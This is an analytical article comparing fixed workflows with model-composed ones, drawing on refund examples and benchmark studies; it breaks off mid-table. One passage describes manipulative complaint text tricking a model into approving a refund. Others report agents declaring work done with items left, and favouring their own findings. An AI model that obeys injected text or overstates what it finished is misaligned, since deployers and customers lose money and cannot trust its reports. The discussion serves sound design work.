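# Workflows composed at run time and software written in advance: what is lost and gained when the process is not fully known before it runs

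## Who decides the next step

A business process, such as paying an invoice, opening an account or refunding a customer, is a series of steps that an organisation repeats for each case. Software that runs the process needs rules for which step comes next, which programmers call control flow. In a refund process, the rule "If the order is less than thirty days old, issue the refund; otherwise, close the ticket" is control flow, while looking up the order and writing to the customer are the work inside the steps.

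For decades, people wrote, tested and approved a program's control flow before the first request arrived. Now a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and answers text with text) can choose the order of steps itself, given a goal and a set of tools. It can also do a single task, such as drafting an email, inside a process whose order a programmer fixed years ago. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft frames the choice as "who should decide what happens next?" and places systems on a range from code without any model to a model that picks every step.

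That line doesn't show *when* the decision is made. A model can set the order of all the steps in advance, by writing a program for the current request, and then make no further decisions about that order. Including timing gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the order of steps | When | What the model does |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary code | A programmer | Before any request | Nothing |
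| Fixed workflow with a model inside some steps | A programmer | Before any request | Work inside a step, such as reading a complaint |
| Stepwise agent | A model | During the run, one step at a time | Chooses an action, sees the result, chooses again |
| Generated script | A model | After the request, before the run | Writes the whole plan as a program, which other software executes |

Ordinary code and fixed workflows are *pre-authored workflows*, in which people decide the steps, branches and order before any request arrives. Stepwise agents and generated scripts are *runtime-composed workflows*, in which a model decides the steps or their order after a request arrives.

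Common usage is looser than this. The best-known distinction comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024), which defines a workflow as a system in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog note of the same title, welcomed the clarity because most people who say "agent" assume that everyone else shares their definition. But a generated script fits neither category well, because its path is set before it runs but a model wrote that path just beforehand. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* calls this an "AI-written workflow per task" if the system executes the plan without deviation, and an agent if the model may revise the plan mid-run.

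### One refund, four ways

Google's post introducing version 2.0 of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, uses a customer refund as an example. The task has five operations: fetch the purchase history, read the refund policy, issue the refund, send an email, and close the ticket. Google programs it both as a stepwise agent and as a fixed workflow. The plain-code and generated-script versions here are additions to Google's example.

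In ordinary code, a programmer has to turn the refund policy into conditions on data. The customer fills in a form, and the program compares the purchase date with a limit and checks whether the customer ticked "defective". Anyone who reads the code can work out in advance what will happen for every possible form. The drawback is that the form has to capture everything that matters, and it has no place for a customer to explain that the kettle worked until the lid melted.

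Google's fixed workflow sets the order of the steps in code and uses a model in two places. A function fetches the purchase history. A model then reads the complaint, looks up the policy and answers "true" or "false". The *runtime*, the ordinary software that executes the steps, enforces limits and stores results, then acts on the answer. If the answer is "true", it issues the refund, starts a second model to write and send the email, and closes the ticket. If the answer is "false", it closes the ticket.

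The graph has two paths, and anyone can read both before a customer writes in. A reviewer can see, for example, that a customer whose claim fails gets no email and the ticket just closes, whether or not Google intended that. The line of code that picks the branch has another problem, because it looks for the letters "true" anywhere in the model's answer. The prompt asks for exactly "true" or "false", but a model that replied "it is not true that this customer qualifies" would trigger a refund. The graph doesn't show the verdict in a given case, since that comes from the model. This also limits a security claim that Google makes for the design. Google argues that if a complaint contains text meant to manipulate the model, the runtime has no path to an unauthorised action. That holds for actions outside the graph, but the refund is inside it, so text that manipulated the model into answering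 "true" would trigger one.

In the agent version the same five operations become tools, and the order of steps becomes a numbered list in the prompt, with an instruction to follow it strictly. A *tool call* is a request by the model for outside software to do something: the model outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it, the runtime carries out the operation, and the result joins the model's context, the text that the model works from. Then the model reads that text again and makes its next choice. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give the loop in symbols. At step *t* the context is

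cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each *o* is an observation (a result coming back) and each *a* an action, and the agent picks its next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). The third action depends on the third observation, which does not exist until the second action has run. Nobody can write the path down earlier than that, the model included.

The list of tools, the prompt, and any cap on the number of steps are still known before the run. An agent without a refund tool cannot issue a refund. But five tools allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different sequences of five calls, and Google's list describes one of them. The prompt makes that sequence likely. Google suggests, as an illustration and without data, that an agent might follow the process exactly 95 times in 100 and otherwise skip a step or let a failure pass. The first full description of the process is the *trace*, the time-ordered record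 of what one run did, which is complete only when the run ends.

An agent can help the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, handle cases that no programmer foresaw. For example, the purchase history may come back empty because the customer bought the kettle under another email address, which the complaint mentions. A fixed workflow passes the empty record to the policy check, but an agent can find the other address in the complaint and search again. Google, while arguing for fixed graphs, concedes that a traditional workflow covering every edge case is "complex and impractical".

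### A plan written as a program

A generated script would be more than one refund needs. It is better suited to a recall of the kettle, when two hundred requests arrive in several languages and no one has written a process for handling them.

The clearest working example of the technique is dynamic workflows, a feature of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* dates its launch as a research preview to 28 May 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* now lists it as generally available. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the user describes a task, Claude writes a JavaScript program for it, and a runtime executes the program in the background, in an isolated environment separate from the conversation. The program cannot read files or run commands itself,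 so it delegates each piece of work to a *subagent*, a separate model session with its own context. A call to `agent()` starts one subagent, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs a set of them at the same time and waits for all to finish.

For the recall, and supposing that the subagents have the five refund tools, the script might look like this:

```javascript
const list = await agent('Find every open refund ticket for the recalled kettle.',
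  { schema: ticketList })

const checks = await pipeline(list.ids, id =>
  agent(`Read ticket ${id}, the purchase history and the policy. Is a refund due?`,
    { schema: verdict }))

const due = checks.filter(c => c && c.eligible)

const paid = await pipeline(due, c =>
  agent(`Refund ticket ${c.id}, email the customer and close the ticket.`))

return { asked: list.ids.length, paid: paid.filter(Boolean).length }
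```

`ticketList` and `verdict` stand for short descriptions of the data a subagent must return, and a real script would spell these out. The runtime checks each answer against its description, and the call fails if the subagent's output still does not match after five attempts. The list of tickets, the two hundred verdicts and the shorter list of refunds due stay in the script's variables. Claude's context receives only the last line, which gives the number of tickets and the number the script counts as paid.

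Reading the script reveals a good deal before any money moves. For *n* tickets it starts at most 1 + 2*n* subagents, so 401 for two hundred tickets, which is under the runtime's limit of 1,000 per run. By default, up to 16 work at once. No refund can start until every check has finished. A reader can also find faults. Customers whose claims fail hear nothing, as in Google's graph, and here their tickets also stay open. The count at the end can be too high, because it includes any subagent that returned text, even if the text says the payment system rejected the refund.

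When a model starts the same subagents one by one instead of writing a program to do it, it plans and executes in a single context. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) attributes three problems to this. Over a long job, Claude may deal with 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declare the work finished. It tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them. And when the runtime condenses a long conversation to make it fit, early instructions such as "don't do X" can be lost. The post reports these problems from experience and gives no measurements. Still, it is easy to see how a program would help with the first one, because a loop over 50 items makes 50 calls and no model has to remember how many remain. But the loop covers only the items on its list. If the first subagent in the recall script finds 180 of the 200 tickets, the script will process 180 and stop.

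Other companies have adopted the design. CodeBuddy's *Dynamic Workflows* describes a nearly identical JavaScript feature. In Pydantic's version, the developer supplies a catalogue of named subagents, the model writes Python that calls them, and only the final value returns to the model. GitHub followed with a public preview for Copilot on 1 October 2026. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) explains that a program, written by the user or by Copilot, defines the steps, where agents are used and what happens to their results, while the agents handle what needs judgement. In GitHub's example, which investigates a service failure, code collects the logs, independent agents each analyse a different system, and the workflow combines their findings into a timeline, following the same steps on every run. GitHub contrasts this with its `/fleet` command, under which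 Copilot itself assigns work to subagents and coordinates them.

The term "dynamic workflows" is used for both pre-authored and runtime-composed workflows. In Google's ADK 2.0, it means control flow that developers write by hand in Python, so it is pre-authored. A script that Claude writes for one request is runtime-composed. Copilot's feature can be either, depending on who wrote the program and whether it was written before or after the request came in.

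*Dynamic Workflows* (Sizikov, 2026) gives an example of such generated code from outside a vendor's documentation. Sizikov had Copilot convert an old customer-support demonstration, which had existed only as written instructions for agents, into a program. The program translates the customer's message, has a subagent classify its mood, and passes it to one of three responders. If the classification fails, one short expression sets the mood to "Neutral", so a customer furious about a broken order would go to the responder meant for neutral enquiries. The program marks such a run as "degraded", and a reader who dislikes the fallback can change it in a few seconds.

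### Earlier attempts

Software has long been used to set the order of work, starting with workflow engines, which spread in the 1990s and moved control flow out of individual applications into a separate description of the process. In *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) trace the development from paper forms and checklists to suites in which analysts draw a process in a standard notation and an engine routes each case between people and systems. For example, an engine handling a loan application checks how far the application has got and whether a given employee may act on it, then triggers the next task. It can do this only in situations that somebody anticipated. Dumas and colleagues note that in any other situation, an automated system halts or waits for a person.

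Some work consists mostly of such situations. In a criminal investigation, one of Dumas and colleagues' examples, detectives choose each step based on the last. *A Grammatical Approach for Distributed Business Process Management* (2021) describes process researchers' answer, adaptive case management, in which the software keeps the case and its data together and the people who know the work adapt the process as they go. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, issued a notation for it. This approach accommodates unpredictable cases, but a person still has to choose the next step.

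Researchers on web services, programs that other programs call over a network, tried to automate the choice of steps. If every service carries a formal description of its preconditions and effects, a planning program can search for a sequence that leads from the present state to the goal, as *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014) sets out. "Issue refund" would require an approved claim and result in a repaid customer. Evren Sirin and colleagues published a planner of this kind in 2004, according to the bibliography of *Automatic Web Service Composition* (2020). It is the closest ancestor of the generated script, since software composes a plan for each request. Its weak point was its reliance on formal descriptions. *Extending OWL-S for the Composition of Web Services* (2012) concluded that selecting and matching services automatically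 worked well within the standards but became harder with every departure from them. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) adds that several approaches rested on restrictive assumptions, and it lists failed and timed-out services among the contingencies that a composition may meet once it runs. Language models don't need formal descriptions because they can work from ordinary documentation, but they lose the planner's guarantee that the sequence follows from the stated preconditions.

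The stepwise agent took its familiar form in October 2022, when Yao and colleagues had a model alternate written reasoning with actions. Their system answered questions by searching Wikipedia, with one to six worked examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several articles, adding the reasoning raised accuracy slightly, from 25.7% with actions alone to 27.4%. In a hand-labelled sample of failures, 47% were reasoning errors, and the model frequently got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the method's success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and found that small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, were enough to disrupt it. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the error rates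 are a poor guide to agents in 2026, but the structure has lasted. Anthropic describes agents as typically models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and such a loop contains no plan that anyone could inspect.

### What exists before the run

A generated script reacts to results, as a stepwise agent does, so its path is not known in advance. Nobody can tell from the recall script which customers will get their money. But before the first step runs, a reader can read the complete rule that connects results to next steps. In a stepwise agent, that rule is the policy π, which is the model itself, and nobody can read its billions of numbers the way they read code.

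Being able to read the steps before they run is less of an advantage in two cases. The first is inside a script, where every subagent is a stepwise agent. The last prompt in the recall script asks for a refund, an email and a closed ticket, and the subagent decides whether to send the email before or after the payment. A cautious author would give the payment its own call. If a script consists of one `agent()` call with the whole task in it, a reviewer cannot see any of the steps in advance. The second case is when Claude answers one request with a chain of scripts, which Anthropic notes it may do, with one to study the code, one to change it and one to check the result. Jarred Sumner used such a chain to convert Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. One workflow worked out how the program's data structures should carry over, the next rewrote the files,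 and a repair loop followed. When Claude bases the second script on what the first one found, a reviewer cannot read the whole series in advance, only each script before it runs.

With a stepwise agent, a reviewer never has a chance to do even that. Many developers ask the agent to write out a plan first, but the runtime executes whichever tool call comes next, not the plan. Google's five numbered steps were such a plan, and the agent could have skipped any of them.

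## Choosing between a fixed process and one composed for the request

Someone has to write a fixed process in advance, and it handles only the cases its author anticipated. An agent spares the deployer that work, but it has to use a model to choose each step for every request. Researchers can measure these tradeoffs by giving both the same tasks and tools, then comparing their accuracy, cost and running time.

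### The same tools, with and without a fixed order

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, did this on 19 sets of test tasks, from income tax and airline baggage fees to patient records and retail customer service. For each set, a member of the team built the tools. Some were ordinary functions, such as a calculator, and others were "pseudo-tools", which are called like functions but pass a subtask to a language model with only the information it needs. The fixed workflow was a Python program the team wrote to call the tools in a suitable order. For the stepwise agent, they removed the program and let a model choose among the same tools in the loop of reasoning and action that Yao and colleagues introduced. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the model throughout.

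The fixed workflows had an average score of 0.64 and the agent 0.56. For most sets, the score is the share of tasks answered correctly. The fixed workflows were more accurate on 12 of the 19 sets. They were also cheaper on all 19, at $0.70 per 100 tasks overall compared with $1.66 for the agent.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a generated script, for which the model wrote a complete program for each task using the same tools, and a single prompt that a person had tuned by hand, with no tools at all. A selection of the scores:

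| Task | Fixed workflow | Stepwise agent | Generated script | One tuned prompt |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Arithmetic on company reports (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Patient records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Keeping track of moved objects | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Working out a date | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
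| Word problems with a table | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Average of all 19 sets | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Average cost per 100 tasks | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.90 | $0.46 |

FinQA and income tax together account for more than half of the fixed side's total lead. Without them, its average lead drops from 0.08 to 0.04 across the remaining 17 sets. On FinQA, the agent scored 0.32, while the same model with an untuned prompt and no tools scored 0.62, so the tools made it worse. Kumar and colleagues report that the agents' tool calls often failed because of errors in syntax or meaning. Part of the FinQA gap therefore reflects how well DeepSeek-V3.1 fills in function inputs, and newer models may well be better at that.

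Some of the close results differ by only one or two tasks. On the rules for basketball trades, the scores of 0.61 and 0.59 represent 28 and 27 correct answers. On retail customer service, the agent completed 30 tasks and the fixed workflow completed 28.

A bigger problem is that the fixed workflows got more human help than the agent did. Over about six weeks, the team tried out different tools and prompts on practice data and wrote what they learned into the workflows. The agent received a default prompt generated from the task description. Kumar and colleagues say they meant to remove the information in the workflow and keep the tools. So the experiment measures how much a good order of steps helps when a person knows it and the agent's prompt leaves it out. It doesn't show how well an agent would have done with the same six weeks of attention, or with the order spelled out in its prompt,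 as in Google's refund agent.

There are hints that it would have done better. The single tuned prompt averaged 0.56, but only 0.50 when Kumar and colleagues disallowed instructions that suggest a procedure to follow. Writing the procedure in plain English therefore raised the average by 0.06, with no program to enforce it. The tools also matter. In a separate test, the agent's accuracy on moved objects rose from 30% to 69% when the team replaced the hand-made tools with ones that a program had derived from records of earlier runs.

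*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's dissertation, tested the value of instructions more directly. Agents received 12 office tasks for a financial assistant, each with either an open brief or a detailed one that specified things like file paths and output format. With the detailed briefs, agents generally passed more of the checks and finished more tasks, with modest changes in the number of steps and in cost. They had more trouble finding files and delivering results to the right place than doing arithmetic. The evidence is thin, since the study used only 12 pairs of tasks, synthetic data and mainly one agent set-up, but it fits the pattern. Some of what a fixed workflow provides is knowledge of the job, which a deployer can also give to an agent.

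### Why the agent costs more

The difference in cost is less of an accident. With the same pseudo-tools on both sides, each pays for the work inside the steps, and the agent also pays a model to decide what comes next. At every decision the model rereads everything that has happened so far. Suppose its instructions take *p* tokens (the word fragments in which companies count and bill text) and each step adds *m* tokens of results. Over *n* steps, the model reads

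*np* + *mn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens just to make its decisions. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 400 per step, that is 9,000 tokens for five steps and 28,000 for ten, so twice the steps means three times the reading. Providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, which softens the growth. A fixed workflow needs none of this reading, because a line of code makes the decision for next to nothing.

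A generated script requires one round of planning, so its average cost of $0.90 fell between those of the other two. Its average accuracy was lower than either's, but results varied widely by task. The script scored higher than both on moved objects and nearly tripled the agent's score on income tax. It scored 0.02 on the basketball rules, which is so low that something other than planning probably failed. Its score of 0.15 on retail customer service is easier to explain, because customers there say what they want over several messages, and a program written at the start has to allow for replies that nobody has seen yet.

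The single prompt usually gets too little attention. It matched the agent's average at less than a third of the cost, and it beat everything else on some sets. It was useless for tasks that need access to other systems, as with patient records. But a deployer whose task is to read something and answer should probably try one good prompt before comparing workflows with agents.

### One workflow per kind of task, or one per request

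People wrote the fixed workflows in that experiment, but a program can also search for one. AFlow starts with a workflow that makes a single model call. A language model proposes a change, and the program runs the new version on practice questions and uses the scores to choose which version to change next. The best version is then used for every request. Researchers call this task-level generation. Because the workflow exists before any request arrives, a reviewer can read and approve it just like a hand-written one. Query-level generation instead produces a new workflow for each question, as happens when a model writes a script for each request.

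*Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed workflows with workflows written for each question on four standard test sets. The fixed workflows were AFlow's best (Top-1), its five best (Top-5), and the best one run five times (Repeat-5). The query-level workflows came from ScoreFlow, which trains a model to write one for each question. For Top-5 and Repeat-5, the paper also reports coverage, the share of questions that at least one of the five attempts answered correctly. All figures are percentages.

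| Test set | Top-1 | Top-5, average | Top-5, coverage | Repeat-5, coverage | New workflow per question |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DROP (reading) | 90.30 | 89.81 | 93.87 | 92.45 | 91.48 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 99.24 | 98.17 | 100.00 | 99.24 | 98.91 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.58 | 95.89 | 97.35 | 96.87 | 97.79 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 82.92 | 79.84 | 87.04 | 83.39 | 84.35 |

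Wang and colleagues conclude that new workflows for each question are not always necessary, because a handful of reusable ones, or even repeated runs of one, cover about as many questions or more. The comparison is uneven, because coverage counts a question if any of five answers is right, while ScoreFlow's score is its average result. A business can send a customer only one answer, so it would need a way to pick the right one out of five. Tests may do that for code, but nothing will for most letters to customers. On GSM8K, even five attempts covered slightly fewer questions than ScoreFlow answered correctly on average.

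The average score with a new workflow for each question was 1.2 to 1.4 points above the best single workflow's average on three of the sets and 0.3 below it on HumanEval. Tailoring helped a little, on tests that mostly left little room for improvement. Whether the extra point is worthwhile to a deployer depends on how much it costs.

Lu, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *MoFlow*, measured it. Their search method builds a workflow step by step, aiming for accuracy, low cost, speed, and steady results across repeated and reworded questions. It can build workflows for a whole kind of task or separately for each question, so they could compare the two within one system. They ran both on six test sets with GPT-5 Mini. The workflows made for individual questions used between 1.1 and 11.6 times as many tokens to produce an answer, with no gain on the other objectives. (The main text of the paper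 gives 1.6 as the upper figure, but the detailed results show 11.6.)

The relative difference in token use was largest on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The task-level search settled on workflows that needed a single round of model calls and about 2,800 tokens, while the query-level workflows averaged more than six rounds and 32,500 tokens. On SWE-Bench, which involves repairing faults in real software, the two used similar amounts, roughly 103,000 and 115,000 tokens. Repairs took a lot of work with either approach, so a tailored plan had less room to add needless steps.

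Those figures exclude the search itself. Building workflows for twenty questions took between 74 million and 452 million tokens, or 3.7 million to 22.6 million per question. The task-level search used somewhat more in total, but a deployer runs it only once.

Lu and colleagues also found that the tailored workflows fitted their questions too closely. They combined all five objectives into one score and divided the score on unseen inputs by the score on the inputs used in the search. A ratio near 1 means that the workflow does about as well on unseen inputs. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the ratio was 0.87 for the task-level search and 0.28 for the query-level search, even though the unseen inputs for the query-level search were only rewordings of the same question.

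This is strong evidence against running a long search for every request. It is less relevant to the scripts in Claude Code or Copilot, where a model writes a program without first testing a tree of candidates. The test sets also favour reuse. Every question in GSM8K is a school maths problem, so one procedure ought to suit nearly all of them, whereas the requests in a company's inbox are more varied.

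Searching for a single workflow also takes many tokens. Wang and colleagues estimated that AFlow used roughly one million to 100 million tokens on their test sets, mostly to run each candidate against all the practice questions. They found that this helped little, since the top candidates performed almost identically. Their own method, SCALE, does the full runs only at the start. After that, the model predicts how well a candidate will do, and SCALE checks the prediction on 1% to 3% of the questions. This cut token use by up to 83%, with an average performance loss of 0.61%.

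### A small stock of workflows

Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBank*, take a middle course: prepare several different workflows in advance, then choose among them when a request arrives. For a set of workflows Ω and a set of questions *D*, they define coverage as

Coverage(Ω) = (1/|*D*|) Σ max *e*(ω, *q*)

where *e*(ω, *q*) is the score of workflow ω on question *q*, the maximum is over the workflows in Ω, and the sum is over the questions. With one workflow this is just its average score. With several, it is the score they would get if someone always picked the right one.

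In a trial with 20 AFlow candidates on MATH, Yuan and colleagues found that choosing workflows by individual accuracy consistently gave lower coverage than choosing workflows that complement each other, because strong candidates often solve the same questions. FlowBank therefore gives extra weight during its search to questions that few of its workflows can solve. It then keeps the smallest set that preserves most of the coverage and trains a separate program to predict which workflow will suit a new question, taking cost into account.

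Across five test sets, FlowBank's average score was 4.26% higher than the best competing automated method's and 14.92% higher than the best hand-made workflow's. These are relative gains, so a 4.26% improvement on a score of 80 would be about 3.4 points. The initial pool includes ScoreFlow, so the final stock can include a workflow generator for questions that no prepared workflow handles well.

In the refund example, this would mean separate processes for returns, warranty claims and lost parcels, and a model that reads the complaint to decide which one applies. Kumar and colleagues did something similar by hand for retail customer service, where a model call picked between variants of the fixed workflow. As long as the stock contains no generator, people can read every path in advance, and the model's only control over the order of steps is one choice from a short list. However, FlowBank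 learns from questions with known answers, so a company would need a record of past requests and of which process handled each one well.

### Fetching medical reports

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a real task rather than on test questions. The task was to download breast-imaging reports from a laboratory's website for a doctor in Brazil. The site wasn't connected to the platform that holds her patients' records, so she had been looking up each patient and saving the files by hand.

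The team automated this in two ways. One was robotic process automation, software that follows a script to click and type through screens. The other was an agent that read each page and chose what to click, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Each ran twice, a week apart, on the same 69 patients. It had to fetch mammogram and ultrasound reports from 2024 and 2025 while leaving out duplicates and a type of pre-surgery letter with a confusingly similar name.

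| | Script | Agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Correct decisions, of 456 | 451 (98.90%) | 440 (96.49%) |
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate files downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

At those speeds, one pass through the patients takes the script about 18 minutes and the agent about four hours. The agent also ran up against daily limits on the team's access to the model, so they had to spread each pass over five days. All five missed reports fell in the first round, and the agent found every report in the second. (Schulz and colleagues also state that both versions downloaded all the expected files for every registered patient. That can't be right for the agent if it missed five.)

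Schulz and colleagues used the logs to trace the script's five mistakes to code that sometimes grabbed the wrong part of the page, or grabbed content before it had loaded. They corrected the code and saw no more errors from that cause. They could only suggest that the agent's mistakes might come from how the model read the reports, and they left explaining the difference between the agent's two rounds to future work.

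Despite its title, the study did not measure maintenance. The website's layout stayed the same throughout, so the script never broke and the agent never had to adapt. The ability to adapt is the main reason to prefer an agent for this kind of job. The cost figures also leave out the programmers' time. To write the script, they had to work out that the site delivers reports in different ways and code four methods of saving a file, each a fallback for the one before. To leave the model less room for error and use fewer tokens, ordinary code filtered the exams, checked for duplicates and saved the files for the agent. The agent was still 13 times slower than the script. The script was plainly better for a stable website, but it is an open question how often the site would have to change before the script lost that advantage.

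### Where a fixed procedure runs out

Social scientists often publish the code and data behind an article, but the code often needs repair before it will run on another computer, because a file has moved, a package is missing or the authors left out part of the analysis. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) took five studies whose code worked and made 130 broken versions, with faults ranging from wrong file paths to missing functions. They counted a repair as successful only if the code reproduced the original results.

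Their fixed procedure ran the code, sent the script and the error messages to a model, ran the corrected version, and repeated this up to five times. They tried it with three models and three amounts of background material, the largest of which included the article and all the supporting scripts. They compared it with two ready-made coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, which could open files, make changes and rerun the analysis in any order for up to 20 minutes.

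The fixed procedure succeeded in 31% to 79% of cases, depending on the difficulty of the faults and the amount of background. The agents succeeded in 69% to 96%. Both agents ran on Qwen3-Coder, one of the three models used in the fixed procedure, so a better model probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

When a model repairs a script, each repair can reveal what the next one needs. Given only the script and an error message, a model can tell that `data/survey.csv` doesn't exist, but it has to guess that the file is in a folder called `input`. An agent can list the folders and look. A programmer could correct this fault in the fixed procedure by adding a list of files to every prompt. But the script may then stop at a missing function whose purpose only the article explains, and once that function is in place, a second script may turn out to expect a different format.

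The size of the gap is less certain. The fixed procedure was limited to five attempts, while the agents had 20 minutes, enough to rerun a short analysis many times. The two ranges of results also overlap, with the fixed procedure's best result above the agents' worst. Shah and colleagues placed the correct results in a separate part of the agents' working environment for the final check, so the comparison depends on the agents not having consulted them. Still, the fixed procedure's weakness makes sense, because it was a loop with one kind of repair, and the job required several kinds of action in an order that depended on what turned up.

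A fixed process gets into trouble when nobody can list the possible inputs, or when the result of one step determines what to look for in the next. The kettle bought under another email address is a small example. A programmer can easily handle that case once it has happened, but the next unexpected case will be different. Variety alone does not cause this trouble. If refund requests differ in twenty unrelated ways, such as currency, language and means of payment, a programmer needs twenty separate checks rather than a branch for each of the million combinations.

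### What should decide it

The agents in these head-to-head tests ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Coder, all weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models should make fewer malformed tool calls, so agents should catch up with fixed workflows in accuracy and perhaps overtake them on some tasks. Fixed workflows are more likely to keep their cost advantage, because agents need model calls for decisions that fixed workflows make in code.

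How many requests fit the process matters most. Kumar and colleagues tested each fixed workflow only on the kind of task it was for, whereas in ordinary business some share *s* of requests will be of a kind that nobody planned for. Suppose that the fixed process fails on all of those and the agent does as well on them as on the rest. With the average scores from the 19 sets, the agent comes out ahead overall when

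0.64 × (1 − *s*) < 0.56

which means when *s* is more than 12.5%, or one request in eight. The exact figure is only as good as those two assumptions, and the second is generous to the agent. But it gives a sense of scale: a process that covers 95% of requests is hard to beat, and one that covers 70% probably isn't.

A deployer can also use a fixed process for the requests that fit it and send the rest to an agent or a person. This requires a way to detect requests that don't fit. Google's refund graph has none, because its model must return "true" or "false" for every complaint, even one about something else.

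How often the websites change also matters. A script for a website that changes every few years needs little maintenance, while one that covers forty suppliers' websites may need a repair every week. An agent might handle some of those changes without help, but Schulz and colleagues' results don't show whether it can, so a deployer should test it on an altered page before relying on it.

A fixed process costs more to build but less to run, so high volume favours it. On the 19 test sets, it saved about one cent per task, so repaying even a day of a programmer's time would take tens of thousands of tasks. On the medical reports, it saved 16 cents per task and more than three minutes of waiting per patient. Writing a fixed process rarely makes sense for a job that comes up once.

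The cost of errors can easily outweigh these running costs. On the date questions, the agent cost 71 cents more per hundred questions and got nine more right, so each extra correct answer cost about 8 cents. If a wrong date costs the business more than that, the agent is worth using, even at three and a half times the price. On FinQA, the fixed workflow was both cheaper and more accurate, so it is the better choice whatever an error costs.

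This arithmetic weights all errors equally, which is reasonable for dates but risky for payments. Google's fixed refund process can pay a customer who doesn't qualify, but its graph has no path that pays the same customer twice in one run. An agent with the same refund tool can make either mistake, and an average score would count each as one error.

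## Stating limits on a plan and checking it before it runs

Google's refund graph has one refund step and no loop, so it needs no explicit rule against paying twice. When a model chooses the steps, that protection is lost unless someone states the rule.

The steps of a workflow composed at run time aren't fixed in advance, so someone has to state what it may do. Writing that statement is harder than it looks, because an old process can contain many limits that nobody remembers choosing. Researchers have also done little work on it. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted the contributions of 355 papers on building agents into five stages of development. Requirements, the stage at which people decide what the software must and must not do, had the smallest share, and testing had the largest.

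*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by 18 researchers, calls the new arrangement "framed autonomy". An agent makes its own decisions within a frame, which is a set of rules and restrictions. A *normative* frame specifies what is obligatory or forbidden, and an *operational* frame specifies how to do the work.

Calvanese and colleagues give the example of an agent that must reject student assignments handed in after the deadline. An operational frame could list three steps: look up the student's name and ID, record them in a database and email the student. The researchers suggest that a single prohibition could replace all three: do not delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then send the email before or after updating the database. But an agent that sends the email and records nothing also obeys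 the prohibition. If the university needs the record, it has to add another rule, whereas the list of steps included the record even if nobody had considered whether it was needed.

### Writing a constraint

A *constraint* is a condition that every permitted run must satisfy, whatever its steps. Since a run leaves a finite list of events, its trace, a constraint divides all possible lists into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Process researchers usually write constraints in linear temporal logic, which adds a few symbols for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

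- □*a* means that *a* holds from now on.
- ◇*a* means that *a* holds now or at some later point.
- ○*a* means that *a* holds at the next step.
- *a* W *b* means that *a* holds until *b* does, or to the end if *b* never does.

Three patterns cover many business rules. The examples below apply each one to a single refund ticket, where "eligible" stands for the moment the policy check finds the claim valid.

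| Pattern | Rule | In temporal logic |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Precedence | No refund before the policy check has found the claim eligible | ¬refund W eligible |
| Response | After a refund, an email must follow at some point | □(refund → ◇email) |
| Absence | There must be no second refund | ¬◇(refund ∧ ○◇refund) |

The simplest absence rule bans an event altogether, as in □¬delete. The version in the table bans a refund that is later followed by another.

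One candidate plan, Plan A, is Google's graph. Another, Plan B, adds a precaution for when the payment system does not confirm the refund.

```text
Plan A                      Plan B

fetch history               fetch history
check policy                check policy
if eligible:                if eligible:
    refund                      refund
    email                       if no confirmation: refund
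close ticket                    email
                            close ticket
```

Plan A has two paths and passes on both. If the claim fails, the plan fetches the history, checks the policy and closes the ticket. There is no refund, so this path can't violate any of the constraints. If the claim succeeds, the policy check comes before the refund, the email comes after the refund, and there is only one refund.

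Plan B has the same two paths and a third, on which the confirmation doesn't arrive:

| Event | Precedence | Response | Absence |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
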